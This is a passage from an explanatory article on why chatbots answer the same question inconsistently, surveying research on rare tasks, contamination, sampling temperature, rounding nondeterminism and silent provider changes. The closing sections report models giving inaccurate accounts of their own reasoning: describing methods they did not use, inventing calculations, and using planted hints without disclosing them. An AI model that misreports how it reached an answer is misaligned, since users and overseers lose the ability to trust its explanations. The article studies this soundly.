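The skew is the same in every row, and because the weights are fixed, it is also the same in all ten of the manager's conversations. So by itself, it pushes every reply towards the same answer.

Skew alone does not make the answers vary. They can vary if the skew and the evidence nearly cancel out, as in the second row, so that sampling produces about seven yeses and three noes. They can also vary if the weight of the annex changes between conversations, because one chain of thought reaches it and another doesn't, or because a new wording draws attention to it. Contradictory training text can split the probabilities regardless of the contract, but it still takes sampling to turn that split into different replies.

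### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Researchers can use shift ciphers to test whether frequency itself matters, because different shifts are about equally hard to decode but not equally common. In a shift cipher, the sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that a shift of 13 is common online, where forums use it to hide spoilers, and that tutorials often use shifts of 1 and 3. Other shifts are rare, although some take fewer steps to decode than a shift of 13. The hidden message can be any text, so researchers can also vary how likely the correct answer is.

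McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict Internet text would do worse on rare tasks and unlikely answers, even when the task has exactly one right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | What varied | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | The hidden message | 51% | 13% |
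| Reversing a list of words | The correct result | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The original sentence | 21% | 11% |

Some of GPT-4's mistakes were fluent sentences. With a shift cipher of 13, it correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." When it had to count 29 letters, it answered 30, which appears much more often in text.

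A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model handled rare versions of tasks far better than its predecessors had. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used many more tokens on the rare version. A gap in accuracy reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order.

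o1-preview's accuracy on the cipher still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may favor likely text both when it writes its chain of thought and when it chooses between possible chains. If so, self-checking would have the same weakness, because a model that judges a decoded message by whether it sounds like English would accept the sentence about the apocalypse.

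These experiments measured accuracy, not whether a model repeats its mistakes. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives a small example in which DeepSeek-R1 tried five times to encode two nonsense words with a shift of 3. The correct result was "udnler coptzh". The model's intermediate steps were right, but all five final answers were wrong. Apart from capitalization, they were "udnler copthz" twice, "udnelr coptzh" twice and "udnler copszh" once.

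One question is weak evidence, but comparing it with letter counting suggests that a shortage of examples can cause either repeated or varying errors, depending on what the wrong answers look like. When the correct count is 29, a model may well answer 30 every time, because 30 is a much more common number. If the correct answer is a string of nonsense, there are many near misses that are all about equally unlikely, so sampling can pick a different one on each attempt.

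All these models are now old. A current chatbot that can run code can decode any shift with a short program. McCoy and colleagues proposed a similar remedy. Their results are better evidence of how frequency affects a model working unaided than of what a chatbot would get wrong today.

### Changed names and numbers

If a test question and its answer leaked into the training text, a model can answer from memory. This contamination makes the model look more accurate, and it makes the model look even more consistent. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of a test's questions and has a 70% chance of being right on each of the others. Its accuracy is 76% instead of 70%, but its pass^4 is

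$$0.2 + 0.8\times 0.7^4 \approx 39\%$$

instead of 24%. New versions of the questions should remove both advantages.

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, which tended to do worse on the new versions, and took this as a sign that language models lack genuine logical reasoning.

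Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounted for some problems being harder than others in every version. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. When the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight models.

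Some of the original finding remains. If names and numbers made no difference, about one model in 20 would reach significance by chance, but eight did. Models that fell short of significance may also be affected, because a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points. However, the number of models that did worse is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same problems with the same larger numbers.

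Długosz and colleagues then varied the prompt to find out what had caused the gap in the eight models. For phi-2, the gap vanished when the model wrote a program and left the calculation to the computer, so the likely problem was arithmetic with larger numbers. For gemma-2b, it vanished when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities first, which suggests that the model had been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. Even for these two, they could not rule out that the models were just very sensitive to the format of the prompt.

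The drop in scores on reworded MMLU questions suggests that contamination is a real problem, but a lower score on altered questions doesn't by itself show that a model had memorised the originals. Długosz and colleagues tested no recent models and none with more than 30 billion weights. The variant families in Humanity's First Exam are a closer guide to larger and newer models, but their questions were new, so they test robustness more than memory.

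### Training data built for the purpose

Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data in full, so outsiders can only estimate how common a task was in the data. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing the data themselves and training a model on nothing else. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this with strings of letters and two operations. One, called R here, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other, S, moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in turn, and the model writes the intermediate string as its chain of thought before the final answer.

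The model was trained on the operation pairs R then R, R then S, and S then R. It was right every time on those pairs, but only 0.01% of the time on S then S, which it had never seen. Its intermediate strings for S then S were all correct, so it failed at the second operation.

The training set suggests why. In every example that began with S, the second operation was R, so a model could get all of these examples right by always following S with R, without reading the second instruction. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the model fell back on the most similar combination it had seen. This is a clear case of skewed data producing the same kind of error repeatedly.

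In another version of the experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on R then S, and tested it on S then R. Every final answer was right even though every chain of thought was wrong, because the two operations give the same result in either order. The model had evidently applied them in the order it was trained on, and checking only its answers would not have revealed this.

The failures were easy to repair, because the model quickly learned the missing combination when it made up about 0.015% of the examples in later training. Similar weaknesses appeared when the strings were longer or shorter than in training. A model trained on four-letter strings tended to add or drop letters until its working had the length used in training.

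The paper also offers a theorem. Let $B$ be the largest possible loss on a problem, $\Delta$ the distance between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, and $n$ the number of training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This inequality does not predict the failures. When the test contains only combinations absent from training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss, so the inequality holds however well or badly the model does.

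In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that the experiment's task requires only computation, while much of what reasoning models do is choose between approaches and back out of wrong ones. He also criticises the experiment for using a model with only about 600,000 weights. Finally, he argues that people also reason badly outside their own field, so the paper should have compared the models with people before calling the models' reasoning a mirage.

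The latest version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. It reports similar trends in models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch and in two larger models, of 8 and 14 billion, fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Goedecke's objection about the task still stands, but whether the process deserves to be called reasoning matters less for consistency than whether leading models trained on vast and varied text have comparable gaps. For The Decoder's article *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, the reporter retried one of the paper's examples, in which a model contradicted itself about whether the United States was founded in a leap year. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved it.

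Other purpose-built data has led to much better generalisation. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a small model that learned to follow a chain of links when rewarded only for correct final answers. Its training examples needed at most four steps, but the model solved every test example, including some that needed 11. The theory behind the result requires the training data to contain enough simple examples. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on worked chains of thought could handle new combinations within a task, which earlier studies had reported as difficult.

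These experiments differ in their tasks and training methods, so they don't isolate what caused their results to differ. But they rule out the broad claim that such models can only repeat combinations they have seen. More plausibly, a model learns the general rule when shortcuts fail on its training data, and may learn a shortcut when one works.

### Mistakes and corrections in the training text

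A model trained on text that contains mistakes doesn't necessarily learn to make them. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with computer-generated arithmetic problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out everything it depends on. They inserted such false starts into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step.

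Models trained on solutions that included false starts did better than models trained on perfect ones. On one set of the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78% to about 94% when the chance of a false start at each step was one half. Both were trained on the same number of tokens, so the models trained on false starts had fewer problems to learn from.

The false starts did little harm because they were spread across many different wrong continuations. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples go wrong there. Each correct continuation appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a correct one is still the best prediction. But if most writers make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the most likely text, and a model that predicts well will repeat it.

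Ordinary text contains few worked corrections because, as Ye and colleagues point out, writers who notice a mistake delete it before publishing. They found that a model trained only on perfect solutions could detect most of its false starts but not easily correct them. A detector trained on the model's internal states was 99% accurate overall, but having the model try again whenever the detector flagged a false start raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. Light fine-tuning on corrections, which adjusts few parameters, didn't teach the model to correct itself, while full retraining did but took about as much compute as pretraining on corrections from the start.

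Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked for the effects of missing corrections in existing models. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of problems on which the model still reached the right answer, the self-correction blind spot is

$$1-\frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

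The score is 0 for a model that corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and 1 for a model that never corrects its own. The average for 14 open non-reasoning models was 0.645. These models corrected some errors when they came from the user but accepted the same errors in their own output. Repeating a question would not reveal this inconsistency.

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data. In five common sets of fine-tuning examples, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Some of that difference must reflect length, since chains of thought are much longer than ordinary replies. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets reduced its blind spot by 76%, which is stronger evidence.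 Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

This appears to contradict Ye and colleagues, because Tsui's fine-tuning was also the light kind. The models' earlier training probably explains the difference. Ye and colleagues started from a model that had never seen a correction, whereas Llama's pretraining text must have included some. Simply adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training at all, reduced the blind spot by 89% on average across Tsui's models. The ability to correct was already there, and the fine-tuning mostly made the models use it. (An earlier paper, *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), also reported gains from fine-tuning on corrected mistakes, though on a test of common sense the gain was only about one point.)

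Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not show that models miss two thirds of the mistakes they could correct in ordinary use. When models saw their own natural, uncorrected errors again as if a user had written them, they corrected only 4% to 11%. Tsui treats this as a lower limit on how many they knew enough to correct. So if the manager pasted the chatbot's reading of clause 14 into a new conversation as a colleague's opinion, the chatbot might find a mistake it had missed, but it probably wouldn't.

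*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on how an error spreads through the model's computation. It represents the effect of each step on the next as a matrix and multiplies these matrices. The spectral radius of the product measures, roughly, whether a disturbance shrinks or persists when the process repeats. According to the theory, a blind spot arises exactly when this number is at least one, and a word like "Wait" works if its effect is strong enough to overcome the error. The predictions matched measured blind spots to within about 3%. Both explanations can be right, since the matrices depend on the model's weights, which depend on the training data.

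### When irrelevant context outweighs a stereotype

A language model may learn stereotypes from skewed training data. If mechanics are usually men in the training text, the model should tend to write "he" for a mechanic whose gender isn't stated. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested how stable this tendency is. They had five open models choose a masculine or feminine pronoun for sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair".

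When the sentence stood alone, four of the five models' pronoun choices correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. The researchers then put another sentence in front, with a pronoun that referred to the other person. For example, a sentence about the customer's car being ready in the morning might use "her" or "his" for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic's gender. The correlations weakened and in most cases vanished. In most models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's, and models usually used the same gender for both. Unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had smaller effects.

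A skew towards "he" for mechanics can't explain why the same model writes "she" when the customer is a woman. But the skew may remain even when the correlation disappears. Suppose that a model's odds of writing "she" are 1 to 4 for a mechanic and 4 to 1 for a nurse, and that a feminine pronoun in the previous sentence multiplies both by 50. The probability of "she" then rises from 20% to 93% for the mechanic and from 80% to 99.5% for the nurse. The odds for the nurse are still 16 times those for the mechanic, but the stereotype now has little effect on which pronoun the model chooses.

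The habit of repeating a pronoun could also come from the training data. Nearby pronouns in ordinary text often refer to the same person, so repeating the last one tends to be a good prediction. In that case the data would still be the cause, but through a general pattern of language rather than a belief about mechanics.

Kumar and colleagues have evidence against an explanation that relies only on such fixed tendencies. They tested statistically whether each sentence could have its own underlying probability of "she", which the earlier pronoun merely raises or lowers. This did not hold for between 19% and 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, because the pronoun's effect depended on the particular combination of sentences. But this measure is unstable. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, more than a quarter of pairs showed the effect when the masculine option came first in the prompt, and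 only 3% when the feminine option did. The study also had no human comparison and tested no leading models.

When the sentence stood alone, the order of the two options also generally predicted the model's choice better than the stereotype did. Such order effects need not come from the data, because the architecture also makes them more likely. Song and colleagues report that biases developers have reduced in one context often return in another, as one would expect if context helps determine how strongly a bias affects the answer.

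## Sampling, numerical noise and changes in the service

Token limits, training objectives and skewed data may each explain why a model leans towards a wrong answer. But the manager's ten replies can also differ because the software draws tokens at random, rounding errors vary between requests, or the provider changed something between conversations. All three can happen without a flaw in what the model learned, so anyone blaming its training should rule them out first.

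### Temperature

Lowering the temperature makes the software favour the likelier tokens more strongly. The table shows the effect on the 70/30 split in the contract example and on a nearly even split.

| Temperature | Yes, from a 70/30 split | All ten replies agree | Yes, from a 51/49 split | All ten replies agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% | 51% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 19% | 52% | 0.2% |
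| 0.2 | 98.6% | 87% | 55% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 60% | 0.6% |

A low temperature nearly eliminates disagreement when the model has a clear favourite, but does very little when two answers are almost tied.

The table applies when a single token determines the answer. With a chain of thought, temperature affects the choice of every token, and picking the most likely token at each step may not lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a chain can open in four ways. One opening, with a probability of 30%, goes straight to the annex and leads to no. The other three, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 20%, start from clause 14 and lead to yes. At temperature 1, about seven in ten replies are yes, but at temperature 0 the software always picks the annex opening, so every reply is no.

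Setting the temperature to 0 can change a model's average score as well as its consistency. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Miller's example in which the expected score on true-or-false questions rises from 2/3 to 3/4. This happens, for instance, if the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions. The average chance is then 2/3, but at temperature 0 the model correctly answers every question where its chance is above 1/2, which is 3/4 of them.

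The temperature setting has no effect on some models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support it. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, still accepts requests that include it and gives no warning. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model also accepts the setting, but it has no effect. A researcher could easily report results "at temperature 0" that came from ordinary sampling.

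### Why temperature 0 can still give different replies

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model does a huge number of such sums for each token.

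Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the changes in order to the way servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the manager's reply can depend on how many other people are using the chatbot, although the model doesn't draw on their messages to write it. The paper also reports that repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most models, gave exactly the same result every time. This contradicts a common explanation, that GPUs do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish.

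The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 distinct completions. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company replaced the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

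The eighty completions can differ in wording without giving different answers. The first divergence, between "Queens" and "New York City", didn't affect the truth of the reply, because Queens is part of New York City. But longer replies have more chances to diverge. If only 78 in 1,000 replies follow the most common text to the end of 1,000 tokens, the average rate of departure from it is about one in 400 tokens. At that rate, two chains of thought of 10,000 tokens would almost never match. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues saw agents vary so much between runs at temperature 0.

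The fix makes models slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had not yet fully optimised the software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a free program for running models, so people who run their own models can get identical replies. Customers of commercial services generally don't have this option, and according to *GYROval*, hosted services offered no guarantee of deterministic output as of September 2026.

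### How far hardware can move the results

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding affects accuracy. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They also varied the precision of the arithmetic. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three significant digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. These are the standard deviations across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

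| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Tokens per answer, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 0 | 9,349 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0 | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 |

The paper's summary describes the first row as up to 9% variation in accuracy, which understates the variation. A standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 set-ups means that the best and worst differed by at least six problems out of 30, or 20 points. Tossing a coin for each problem would produce about the same spread. On hard problems with long chains of thought, rounding alone can evidently make a small reasoning model's accuracy vary about as much as sampling does.

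On a set of 500 easier problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one percentage point, although over 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their wording. Its conclusions may have varied more than its accuracy, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. With full 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), only 2.2% of answers differed at all, but FP32 doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues therefore also propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as consistent.

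These models have 7 or 8 billion weights, and the researchers tested no model with more than 70 billion. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, which accounts for some of the difference in how much their answer lengths varied.

### Rounding only tips near-even choices

In one pair of runs, the outputs first differed where the model had to choose between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" was more likely, at 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, the two were almost equally likely, at 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model chose "have". Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens are often this close in probability in reasoning models.

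Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran each question 50 times on four open models, in batches with other questions, and recorded the probability of every leading token. Rounding noticeably changed probabilities that were between about 0.1 and 0.9 but hardly affected those near 0 or 1. The pattern was nearly the same for every model and chip.

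The reason is mathematical. Rounding disturbs the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities, and disturbs them by similar amounts whatever the probability. If the logarithm of the odds on a token shifts by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ changes by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half. A shift of 0.1 moves 50% to 52.5%, but moves 99% only to 99.1%.

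The formula also gives a rough idea of how rounding could affect the contract question. In the "know" and "have" example, the log-odds shifted by about 0.12 between the two runs. Turning a 70/30 preference into a tie takes a shift of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, which is about seven times as much. Rounding could cause larger shifts than the one in this example, but if a single token decided the answer, it would very rarely overturn a preference that strong.

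Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding probably has a real effect on text generated at higher temperatures too. But the manager would struggle to notice it. If rounding moves the probability of "yes" between 68% and 72% from one request to the next, about seven replies in ten are still "yes", and random sampling accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

At temperature 0, by contrast, a tiny change to a model can easily alter its output when two tokens are almost equally likely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) proved in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that as temperature approaches zero, such a change becomes extremely easy to detect from prompts where two tokens tie for most likely, but undetectable from prompts with one clear favourite. They looked for prompts that produce ties on 131 live services covering 78 models, and found them easily on most. They searched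 random inputs, so the result doesn't show how often real questions produce ties.

A small disturbance can have a large effect in a long chain of thought. When two harmless words are almost equally likely early in the chain, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and that choice can determine whether the chain reaches the annex. A chain that reaches it may end in a confident no, and one that doesn't may end in a confident yes. Rounding doesn't explain why the model has so many chains that miss the annex. If every likely chain covered the annex, the same rounding would change the wording of the replies but not the answer.

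*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making models deterministic. The contract question illustrates one reason to agree, which is that removing the variation also removes a warning. The manager can see from seven yeses and three noes that something is wrong. A deterministic model would give ten identical replies, which look trustworthy even when they come from the same 70/30 split.

### Silent changes to a service

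A provider can change a model or the software around it without telling its customers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services hourly for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuated even when nothing had changed, so the researchers tested for lasting shifts in the average. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, with rates between 0.8 and 2.2 per service per year.

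The method can detect a single step of further training, so many of these changes may have made no practical difference. It also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. Chauvin and colleagues point out that providers could switch to a smaller model at busy times, but their data do not show that any did.

Incident reports from AI companies reveal more about causes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context window. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company balanced traffic. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters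 into English replies.

The third fault was in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. With certain batch sizes, it sometimes dropped the most likely token, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Unlike ordinary rounding, a fault like this can change the answer even when one token is far more likely than the others. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 99% will answer something else if the software drops "yes" from the list.

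Anthropic's tests missed these problems, partly because their results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints prompted the investigation.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers a different kind of problem. The programming interface was unaffected, but three changes had made Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and related products worse:

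- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The software was supposed to do this only once. Claude became forgetful and repeated itself.
- On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in its final reply. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

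The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Their causes also overlap with the usual explanations of inconsistency, because less effort and shorter replies leave a model less room to reason, and deleting its reasoning removes context. But here the limits came from the product, and Anthropic could remove them without retraining the model.

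OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company removed it. Accuracy fell as the software replaced more of a long conversation with summaries, and users were relying on this feature more often. A sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

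Users may also perceive a decline that no measurement confirms. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that tests Claude Opus 5.5 and a control model on the same 78 hard questions every day. It showed no change up to 23 October 2026. The next day, a departing member of the Claude Code team asked whether the model had become "dumber", in a public post that drew more than 900,000 views. The tracker had no finished reading for that day, so it could not confirm or refute the complaint. It also fixes the effort setting, so it would have missed a change to the default like the one in March.

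## What a model's own explanation of its inconsistency is worth

Suppose the manager tells the chatbot that it answered yes in seven conversations and no in three, and asks why. The chatbot might well cite token limits, training trade-offs and biased data. These are real causes of inconsistency, so the reply may be correct. But it is evidence about why the answers on clause 14 differed only if something in those ten conversations influenced what the chatbot wrote. A model trained on many articles about chatbots' weaknesses could produce the same list without that influence.

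### What the model can look back on

The model generates its explanation as new text, like any other reply. If the manager asks in a new conversation, the model has nothing from the earlier ten except what the manager pastes in or the product carries over. It can't look up its training data, and it has information about its output limit only if its training text or the operator's instructions mention it. Its claims about either are general knowledge that any other chatbot could supply.

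Within the same conversation, the model can reread its answer, and its chain of thought if the software has kept it. It can also use results computed from its hidden states for earlier tokens, which the software usually stores to avoid repeating the work. But training shaped those states to predict text, and they need not contain any record of why the model gave one answer rather than another. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 70% and the random draw produced "no", the true answer to "Why no and not yes?" is chance, but the chatbot will probably cite the annex.

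*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) shows that some models do use the earlier states. Lindsey asked Claude models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, then replaced the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. Lindsey then added a pattern of numbers representing "bread" to the hidden states from before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now called the word an accident less often and gave reasons for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect, so the model must have been comparing the word with its earlier states. It had some access to whether the word was expected, but it made up the reasons it gave.

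### Stated methods and actual methods

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of its method with the computation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the model approximates the answer while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

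Sometimes the stated method is accurate. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step Claude described, the square root of 64. On problems that required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported a calculation that they found no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. The missing calculation is weaker evidence than the addition example, because the tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

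Other researchers test stated reasoning by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used such hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their chains of thought. This test is becoming less useful because planted hints change newer models' answers less often, and when a hint doesn't change the answer, researchers can't tell whether the model would have mentioned using it.

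### Six models and a teenager's exam answer

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) collected six models' explanations of their own errors. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old's was mostly about ice hockey. The models had to match each answer to an age and gender and state their confidence. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct labels and asked the model why it had made its choices.

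The table gives accuracy and confidence when the models had no information about where the answers came from. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The last column covers all the sessions with explanations, including some with extra context.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
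| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 108 of its 114 explanations began by thanking the user. But it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, and it attributed the teenager's answer to an adult 90% of the time. Lee says that it described the bias best of all the models even though it was the most affected by it, and concludes that explaining an error well is not a sign of good judgment.

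That conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes, and among the other five models, the more accurate ones tended to mention them more. Lee also counted uses of a word stem and didn't assess the quality of the explanations. DeepSeek probably had stereotyped the writers, as it said, but it said so after seeing the correct labels, and anyone who saw a formal answer labelled "17" could have given the same diagnosis. Each session started afresh, so the study doesn't test whether admitting the bias would have helped DeepSeek avoid it next time.

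The explanations attributed errors to the text or the setup in only 4 of the 603 sessions. Blaming the texts would have been reasonable, because Lee had chosen them for their misleading style. The setup also caused errors. When Lee introduced the answers as coming from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. None of Claude's 96 explanations, 36 of which came from sessions with that introduction, attributed errors to the text or the setup. The explanations apparently omitted a cause that Lee found by changing the introduction, although Lee searched for set phrases and could have missed a remark such as "I read too much into the college setting".

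The study used only three texts on one topic and had no human comparison, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often models misjudge writers in general.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

The manager could ask a more specific question, such as what would have to be different in the contract for the chatbot to say no. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on questions like this. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, then had to change those details so that it would have made the opposite prediction. The researchers gave the edited details to the same model in a new conversation. They had also collected its predictions for every combination of age and education in the dataset, so they knew the smallest change that would have worked.

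With no other instructions, the models' edits reversed the income prediction 97% of the time on average, but were often far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house the data allowed, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. This answer is true but uninformative, like telling the manager that the answer would be no if the contract banned termination altogether.

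When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any of the three datasets, and reasoning models had no clear advantage.

Random variation in the predictions doesn't explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the model's failed edits still failed under every wording. The model had a fairly stable rule for predicting income but couldn't identify where the rule changed its answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

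### Evidence of some self-knowledge

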